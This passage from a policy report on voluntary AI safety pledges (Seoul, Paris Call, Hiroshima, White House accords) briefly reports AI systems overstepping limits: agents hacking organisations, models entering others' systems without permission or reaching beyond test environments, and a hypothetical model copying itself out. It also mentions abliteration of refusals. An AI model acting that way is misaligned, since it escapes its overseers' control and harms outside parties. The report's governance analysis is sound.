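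Chinese developers also face domestic rules. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, although regulators focus on content rather than catastrophic risk. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of national safety commitments. Disclosure seems to be the weak point there too, since a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results.

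### What the published frameworks contain

Some companies published frameworks that left out conditions they had promised to include. The hardest promise in the Seoul text is to set conditions for halting both development and deployment. METR compared the twelve published policies in December 2025 and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had set both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

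In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

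Under this method, a good framework starts with how much risk the company will accept. The company then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. For example, if a model doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory task, the company might require its filters to block 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing. An outsider could check both numbers. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their tolerance for risk, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

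The wording also tends to let companies decide later what they will do. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the documents are more useful as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

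The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, whereas nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. They also graded companies' documents, which may be better or worse than their practices. A developer with strong safety engineers but a short, vague document would score badly.

We know much less about whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had fully implemented most of their policies, while the institute's index lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report. There are occasional signs that a framework has changed a company's behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger security and safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the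 model had reached a threshold. That is roughly how an if-then commitment is meant to work, but Anthropic ran the process itself, had the protections ready and did not have to give up a model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The public used the model for about three weeks without any published details of its safety tests, until Google released a six-page card in mid-April. A fuller card followed at the end of the month. The model became generally available in June, so Google published the card earlier than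 it had said it would.

In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to dates for its safety reports. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous checks by outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

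The Seoul text gives the critics limited support. It requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google said it had done one. It also requires "public transparency" about how a company implements the commitments, but the only date it sets for this is the original deadline for the framework, which Google had met. The companies also affirmed that they would follow current best practice, including publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. To prove a breach, the critics would have to show that best practice meant reporting on the day of release.

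Developers did not agree that the Seoul commitments required a safety report for every model release. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text defines frontier AI only loosely and does not define deployment at all, so a company could call its model experimental or less than frontier and still say it had kept its promise.

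Google's reading is probably closer to the wording of the pledge, but the members of Parliament are closer to its purpose, since a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model. The text names no body to interpret it, so no one could settle the question. AISI could test Gemini but had no power to decide whether Google had kept its word, and the legislators could do nothing more under the pledge than write a letter.

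### Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause

The second case is the promise to stop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

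Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of reporting by TIME, says the company instead undertook to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for published risk reports and sets out a procedure for external review, so in some respects outsiders should learn more than before.

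Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company might reduce the danger very little if a competitor released an equally capable model a month later.

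In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change, stressing that the views were his own. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. People had the impression that Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was. He is right about the warning, but the company had benefited from that impression for more than two years.

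The stopping rule in the Seoul commitments makes no exception for what competitors do. On a plain reading, a policy that might let a company go ahead anyway is inconsistent with that rule.

One reply is that the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches to all eight paragraphs, as long as they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain. But if that reservation covers the stopping rule itself, a company can cancel the strictest part of the pledge by publishing its reasons, and it is hard to see what the sixteen companies were committing to. The drafting allows this reading, but it seems more natural to read the reservation as covering the methods a company uses to keep risks below its thresholds.

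The second reply is that a company breaks the stopping rule only by going ahead with a model whose risks it cannot control, not merely by changing a policy. To show a breach, someone would need to identify a particular model, the threshold that applied to it and the failure of its safeguards, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

A company can also avoid the stopping rule by changing how it measures risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers assess a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. Suppose again that a model would give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon. If a rival's model already gives the same help, the company can say that its own model adds almost no risk and is therefore below the threshold. Each developer can use the others to justify itself this way, so standards across the industry can fall without any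 company openly dropping a promise.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies that had written down both halves of the stopping rule. The institute's index does not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to be careful with the grades. The changes to the pledges are easier to check, because the companies publish their policies.

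The Seoul commitments were supposed to answer the competitive argument against pausing alone. Most of the leading developers accepted the same stopping rule on the same day, so that no company would have to pause under a rule its rivals had not accepted. But nobody was checking compliance, so each company had good reason to doubt that the others would keep to the rule, and capable Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. METR's policy director called Anthropic's change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that, if there were no clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

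Developers have since begun discussing a collective pause instead. Shortly before the index appeared in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the institute, the proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide that the conditions had been met.

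As with Gemini, no body had the authority to rule on whether Anthropic had broken the Seoul pledge. State laws now require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal duties in California and the European Union. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between April and July 2026.

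### What Paris and New Delhi did with the commitments

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the obvious occasion to review the pledge, because its opening was the deadline. The organisers had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to jobs, investment and the environment. In the final statement, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not list the companies that had missed the deadline or assess the frameworks that others had published days earlier. China signed the statement, but the United States did not, nor did Britain, which had helped to negotiate the Seoul pledge.

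India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with the practical impact of AI as its theme. Companies there made new voluntary promises to share information about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises did not replace or update the Seoul thresholds, and the summit did not examine whether companies had kept their earlier promises. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect within a week of the summit.

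Neither summit assigned anyone to follow up, and the series has no permanent secretariat to do so between meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, discusses giving the series a firmer institutional basis, but it relies on The Midas Project's tracker for its account of what happened after the deadline.

Nonprofit groups have therefore taken on the monitoring, but they cannot compel a company to answer. When the Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine developers in April 2026, Mistral and xAI, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not reply.

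## Public reporting promises from the Hiroshima process to the Paris Call

The Seoul companies promised to publish safety frameworks but had nobody to report to. For the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 created a reporting system in which companies publicly answer a questionnaire. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, runs the system. France sought further commitments at a meeting in Paris in November 2026, where several leading developers promised to publish test results, build shutdown mechanisms and share warnings about incidents. Neither arrangement includes a penalty for companies that fail to deliver.

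### What the Hiroshima code asks companies to report

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and released the code, which lists 11 actions, on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Besides adopting risk management policies, an organisation should test its systems before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect its models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The other actions cover safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

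Italy took over the presidency in 2024 and asked the OECD to carry the process forward, according to TV BUS's opinion piece *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer and launched the final version in February 2025. Its seven sections roughly follow the code, and most questions are open-ended. For example, the OECD asks how organisations test a model before moving it beyond development, and whether they bring in independent experts.

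The OECD publishes the answers on a public website but does not audit or grade them. A developer could give a complete answer by writing that outside experts try to break its models before every major release. A reader still wouldn't know how many experts took part, how long they had, what they found or which releases the developer considers major.

### Who reported and what the reports showed

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. A South Korean preparatory school also reported, because the G7 had addressed its code to any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier development the reports cover. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not report in that round.

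The OECD expects participants to update their reports, and new organisations can join at any time. Before the June 2026 G7 summit at Évian, G7 digital ministers welcomed a few more companies. The opinion piece on TV BUS treats this as an unintended admission that nothing more important had happened. It complains that G7 leaders had already shifted the emphasis at the 2025 Kananaskis summit from safety to reassuring customers so that more of them would adopt AI. The piece also argues that a voluntary code falls far short of controlling what current models can do.

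In September 2025, the OECD published a study of the first 20 reports. It found that organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to assess risk, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. Few organisations outside the largest technology companies used watermarks or similar methods to mark AI-generated content. Such findings can help a government see which practices are common and which it might have to require. But the study relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, so it could not establish whether any particular company did what it described.

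This monitoring is fairly light and carries no sanction. A company that lies in its report might face a consumer-protection or securities claim, though such claims are hard to prove. A company that never reports faces no penalty beyond its absence from a website that few customers visit. Japan still values the process highly. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described it in November 2026 as a common foundation for AI governance and said she would encourage other countries to make effective use of it.

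### France tries the G7 first

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and wanted the group to do more than collect reports. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings in September and October to seek a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that it would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying Politico Europe's reporting, adds that France published only a summary in its own name after the October meeting.

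Twenty days later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 people, many of them on video, which ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. A joint G7 statement needs all seven governments to agree, while an open declaration needs only the governments and companies that want to sign it. The change of venue therefore let France proceed without American agreement, but the United States did not sign. France may have planned the meeting before the G7 talks failed, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) presents it as a continuation of talks between leaders and AI companies at Évian on 17 June. The text was finished less than five months after those talks.

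### What the signatories promised

The French president's office released the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry posted the full version as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories present it as building on earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and a separate "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The verbs in the text vary a good deal from one promise to the next.

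| Subject | Wording of the promise | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | "committed to establishing" | The deadline, the risk limits and who will write it |
| Test results | "agree to publish" | Which findings are "non-sensitive" |
| Safety standards | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | The standards, which national authorities set or recognise |
| Testing by outsiders | "support the evaluation" | When it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
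| Shutdown mechanisms | "commit to implement" | When a developer must use them |
| Incident alerts | "recognize the value of" | Who must be told, and how soon |
| Liability for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" | Any particular law |
| Channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" | How each government will protect them |

**The common evaluation framework** does not exist yet. Governments, researchers and developers have agreed to create one that pays particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They expect help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI. The signatories did not agree on shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Two companies could therefore get the same alarming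 score on the same biological weapons test, and both would be complying even if one withheld its model and the other released it. At Seoul, each company had at least promised to set its own thresholds.

Publishing findings is probably the largest improvement on the OECD questionnaire. Readers would see test results instead of a description of the company's procedures, and a standard format would let them compare models. The signatories also want a shared public repository, which "could" contain testing protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. According to Global News, comparable results would cut through the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models.

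There is good reason to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers grow a pathogen might also help an attacker. But a company can also call a bad score sensitive because it is embarrassing. The signatories could have limited this discretion by requiring companies to publish every score and letting them withhold only the questions and answers. They adopted no such rule, so presumably whoever holds a finding will decide whether it is sensitive.

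**The clause on safety standards** has the strictest wording in the Call. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and the same authorities oversee compliance. Companies must already follow any binding standard their country has, and there is nothing to comply with in a country that has no standard.

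The clause might still matter between these extremes. Suppose Norway's authorities recognise a published method for testing models but do not make it compulsory. A company that signed the Call has arguably promised to follow that method when it operates in Norway. Norway would have stronger grounds to complain than it has now, but it would still need a statute to impose a fine. This is a sensible division of labour if national authorities set standards, but the Call gives them no deadline for doing so.

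**Testing by outsiders** is qualified twice in the same sentence. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices lets developers keep arrangements that already work, such as an agreement with a government institute, but it also lets them keep poor ones. A company that gives outside testers a few days with a finished model can say that this is its existing practice.

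The same sentence commits developers, with no qualifier, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. It sets no deadline, so a dispute like the one over when Google should have reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro could arise under the Call.

**The promise on shutdown mechanisms** is firmer. Developers must be able to restrict, pause or shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". Most earlier promises focused on what happens before a model reaches the public. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, and BetaKit mentions that rogue AI agents had by then tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

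However, a developer can keep this promise by building the switch and never using it. Unlike the Seoul companies, the Paris signatories set no condition under which anyone must stop. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes models that users have downloaded and run on their own machines. Two signatories, Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, have released models that users can download and run themselves.

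In a separate sentence on downloadable models, the developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's internal numbers so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They say that addressing this risk is important but do not promise any particular action. Their language on internal governance is similarly soft, and commits them to "working on" a clear structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

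**The promise on incident alerts** is also weak. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself to a server outside the company, the Call does not specify whether the developer should contact its own government, other governments or rival companies, or how quickly.

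Governments made a clearer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential ways to report systemic risks without retaliation. Journalists and legislators will be able to check whether each government has opened such a channel. An employer can still dismiss a whistleblower unless national law forbids it, so here too governments may need legislation to keep their promise.

French officials described some of these promises in stronger terms than the signatories had used. In the Élysée summary relayed by ABC Color, policymakers "committed" to clarify liability and all sides committed to strengthen alerts. In the text itself, they only recognised the need to clarify liability and the value of strengthening alerts. In a post quoted by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron also claimed that everyone had committed to hold developers accountable.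 The signatories had affirmed accountability as a principle but had not decided who would enforce it.

### Reconciling the lists of signatories

The published lists of signatories do not match. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office named six states and ten companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio.

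The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. It probably took its states from the attendance list. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* distinguishes the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron at the meeting from the six states that signed, and those eight plus France are exactly the nine states on the Dutch page.

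Japan launched the Hiroshima process but stayed out of the declaration, which cites it. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara explained on 10 November that Tokyo was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge a particular approach, ASCII.jp reports. Global News nevertheless counts Japan among the supporters. It is less clear whether Britain signed. The UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the meeting but does not mention a signature. Three weeks later, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

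The Dutch list's omission of Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is harder to explain. Both Stanciuc and the Canadian government include the company, so the Dutch list appears to be either mistaken or an early version. The best-supported count for the first two days is six states and ten companies.

The United States, China, Google and Meta were on none of these lists. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. The European Union sent no official representative, according to Al Bayan, even though it supervises the most capable models sold in Europe. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

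Only five of the 20 Seoul companies signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the newcomers do not compete at the frontier. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face is best known as a platform where developers share models. A common evaluation framework without Google, Meta or any Chinese developer would leave out several of the models that most need evaluation.

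### The dispute over enforcement

Stanciuc reports that the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, objected that the Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, made a similar objection to Global News. He did not object to the content, saying "this is what we need", but argued that it would never work without regulators and people to follow up, because it had not worked before.

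He added that anyone who wanted to know how effective voluntary standards are could ask the families in Tumbler Ridge. In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in that British Columbia town. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier but had not alerted the police. The Call might not have applied to this case, because it involved a dangerous user rather than a dangerous model. But it shows what can happen when a company alone decides whether a warning sign is serious enough to report.

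The Canadian government may also find it awkward to enforce the Call against Cohere, a signatory and Canada's national champion. Shortly before the declaration, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company. If Cohere published incomplete test results, Canada would have a financial interest in not objecting. Nobody has suggested that Canada would stay silent for this reason, but an independent regulator would remove the doubt.

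The signatories also have a reasonable case, arguing in the text that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone. Macron sees such agreements as a first step rather than a substitute for law. In an interview mainly about protecting children, reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans and Canadians to follow, and that it was helping to create the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI. Even Martin-Bariteau accepts that a non-binding statement sends a signal.

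The Élysée also called the declaration the first to bring together company commitments to an international, coordinated response. This seems too generous, since companies from several countries had already made joint commitments at Seoul. The new part is that governments and companies signed the same text. Each side can now cite the other's promises against it, and companies can ask governments where the whistleblower channels and liability rules are.

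Martin-Bariteau's objection is currently the stronger one, because the signatories named nobody to collect the evaluations or check who had published them. They could fix part of this without a treaty by asking an existing body to run the repository and list the missing results every six months. Missed promises would then be noticed, though the signatories would still have no way to penalize them.

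### Principles without signatories

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 ask even less of companies. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks on a text and published ten principles. Among other things, the principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and describe prudence at the frontier as common sense. According to IT-Online (2026), they are meant to frame the values and limits against which people might judge their choices, "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

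Press coverage suggests that the companies contributed to the principles and welcomed them, but did not sign. The headline of the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) could give the impression that they signed, but the Reuters report below it says that the guidelines were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Associated Press report in ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), places company representatives at the launch without mentioning a signature. IT-Online quotes a supportive comment from OpenAI but names no signatories.

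Demis Hassabis, founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. Neither Google nor Nvidia had been on the Paris list a month before. At Buckingham Palace, both companies could support responsible AI without promising to publish test results or build a shutdown switch.

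## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House under Joe Biden in 2023 and under Donald Trump in 2026. A national government has courts, inspectors and prosecutors that a summit lacks, but they need a law to apply, and a president cannot pass one alone.

### What the companies promised in 2023

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Within three months, seven companies had agreed to a text. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce,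 Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They would study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

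Some of the commitments were fairly specific. Red-teamers had to give significant attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and whether a model could copy itself. Other commitments, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", were so loose that almost any company could claim to comply.

The White House also changed which models the pledge covered. In July, it covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could have signed without having to do anything for years. From September, the pledge covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it could apply to smaller developers' new models too.

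### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledge.

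The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
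| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The score for marking content is inflated because companies that make no sound or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84 percent, which would still be the highest score in the table.

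The figure for model weights is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 17 percent, because they score Palantir zero in one part of the study and give it full marks in another. Either figure is low for a promise so important to safety, since a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. At least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned them a point.

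On information sharing, all 16 companies got a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

It is hard to tell how much the pledge changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

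### The limits of public evidence

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer that guarded its weights extremely well would score zero if it kept quiet about its defences because describing them would help a thief.

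The scores may also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for the smallest step that could reasonably count, even when the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers also had to take the companies' descriptions of themselves at face value. The scores are therefore only a rough measure of compliance, though they measure disclosure well.

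Some companies published their own accounts of how they kept the pledge, and the researchers did not always accept them. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise on information sharing by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. A regulator could have asked for the missing documents and decided who was right, but under the pledge readers could only choose between the company's account and the researchers'.

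As a modest remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. The report would say what the company had done about each commitment, and preferably which of those actions it would not have taken without the commitment.

### After the change of president

In October 2023 Biden followed the pledge with an executive order. Among other things, he directed the Commerce Department to require, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

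Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone" with the order, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed them among the building blocks of American safety policy. The voluntary pledges outlived both the administration that had asked for them and the compulsory reporting rule, which lasted 15 months. Their survival is less impressive than it sounds, because the companies had made the promises in their own names, which left Trump little to revoke, and they could easily maintain commitments that nobody was checking.

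A company might also argue that its 2023 pledge has expired. The signatories intended to keep it until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the text leaves unclear whose regulations count. California's law and the EU's AI Act now cover some of those issues.

Trump's own approach to testing began in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models shortly before release. He directed the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity within 30 days. He also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting crimes committed with AI. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony on 21 May, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly warned that voluntary review could become compulsory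 in practice.

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to bind companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives him the power, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Biden relied on a statute for his reporting rule. Trump's order made participation voluntary, so a company can decline a review without breaking any rule. It may still hesitate to do so, because the same government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models that June.

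On 4 August, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules remained private, which made smaller developers unhappy. The rules probably belong to the process Trump created in June. There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret. A small developer cannot prepare for rules it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the large developers follow them.

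### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a new pledge. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while the White House released it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The White House's name follows an order of the same day, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows.

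The signatories were Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some reports replace xAI with SpaceX, which belongs to the same group. The other five companies had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign this time.

The companies had an obvious reason to act, because Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits" in the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. At first none of the layers had a deadline, but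 the companies and the government set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop them hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
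| An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent assessments by an external auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to receive the reports | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

In 2023 the companies promised activities, such as testing models and sharing information. In 2026 they promised a chain of supervision like the one banks use, in which one group runs the controls, another checks them, and both answer to the board. This makes breaches easier to detect, because it is easier to verify that a company has hired an auditor than that it has "empowered" a team. The 2026 accord also covers models during training, before the public can use them.

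The companies promised less than before in two other respects. None of the four points requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, whereas public reporting was one of the eight commitments in 2023. Researchers scoring the new pledge from public documents might learn that every company had an auditor and a board committee, but not what either had said. The companies also set no condition for withholding a model. They promised to fix the problems they identified, but not to delay a model's release until they had.

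### What "morally binding" can mean in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. American law has no general category of morally binding agreements, and courts usually won't enforce promises that rest only on a moral duty. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case of 1825, a man had nursed a sick traveller, whose father then promised in writing to pay the costs but changed his mind. The court thought the father ought to have paid but ruled that he did not have to, because he had received nothing in exchange for his promise.

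In the accord, the companies promise controls and audits, but Trump promises them nothing in return. Without something in return, which lawyers call consideration, a court would probably see the accord as a joint statement of intentions rather than a contract.

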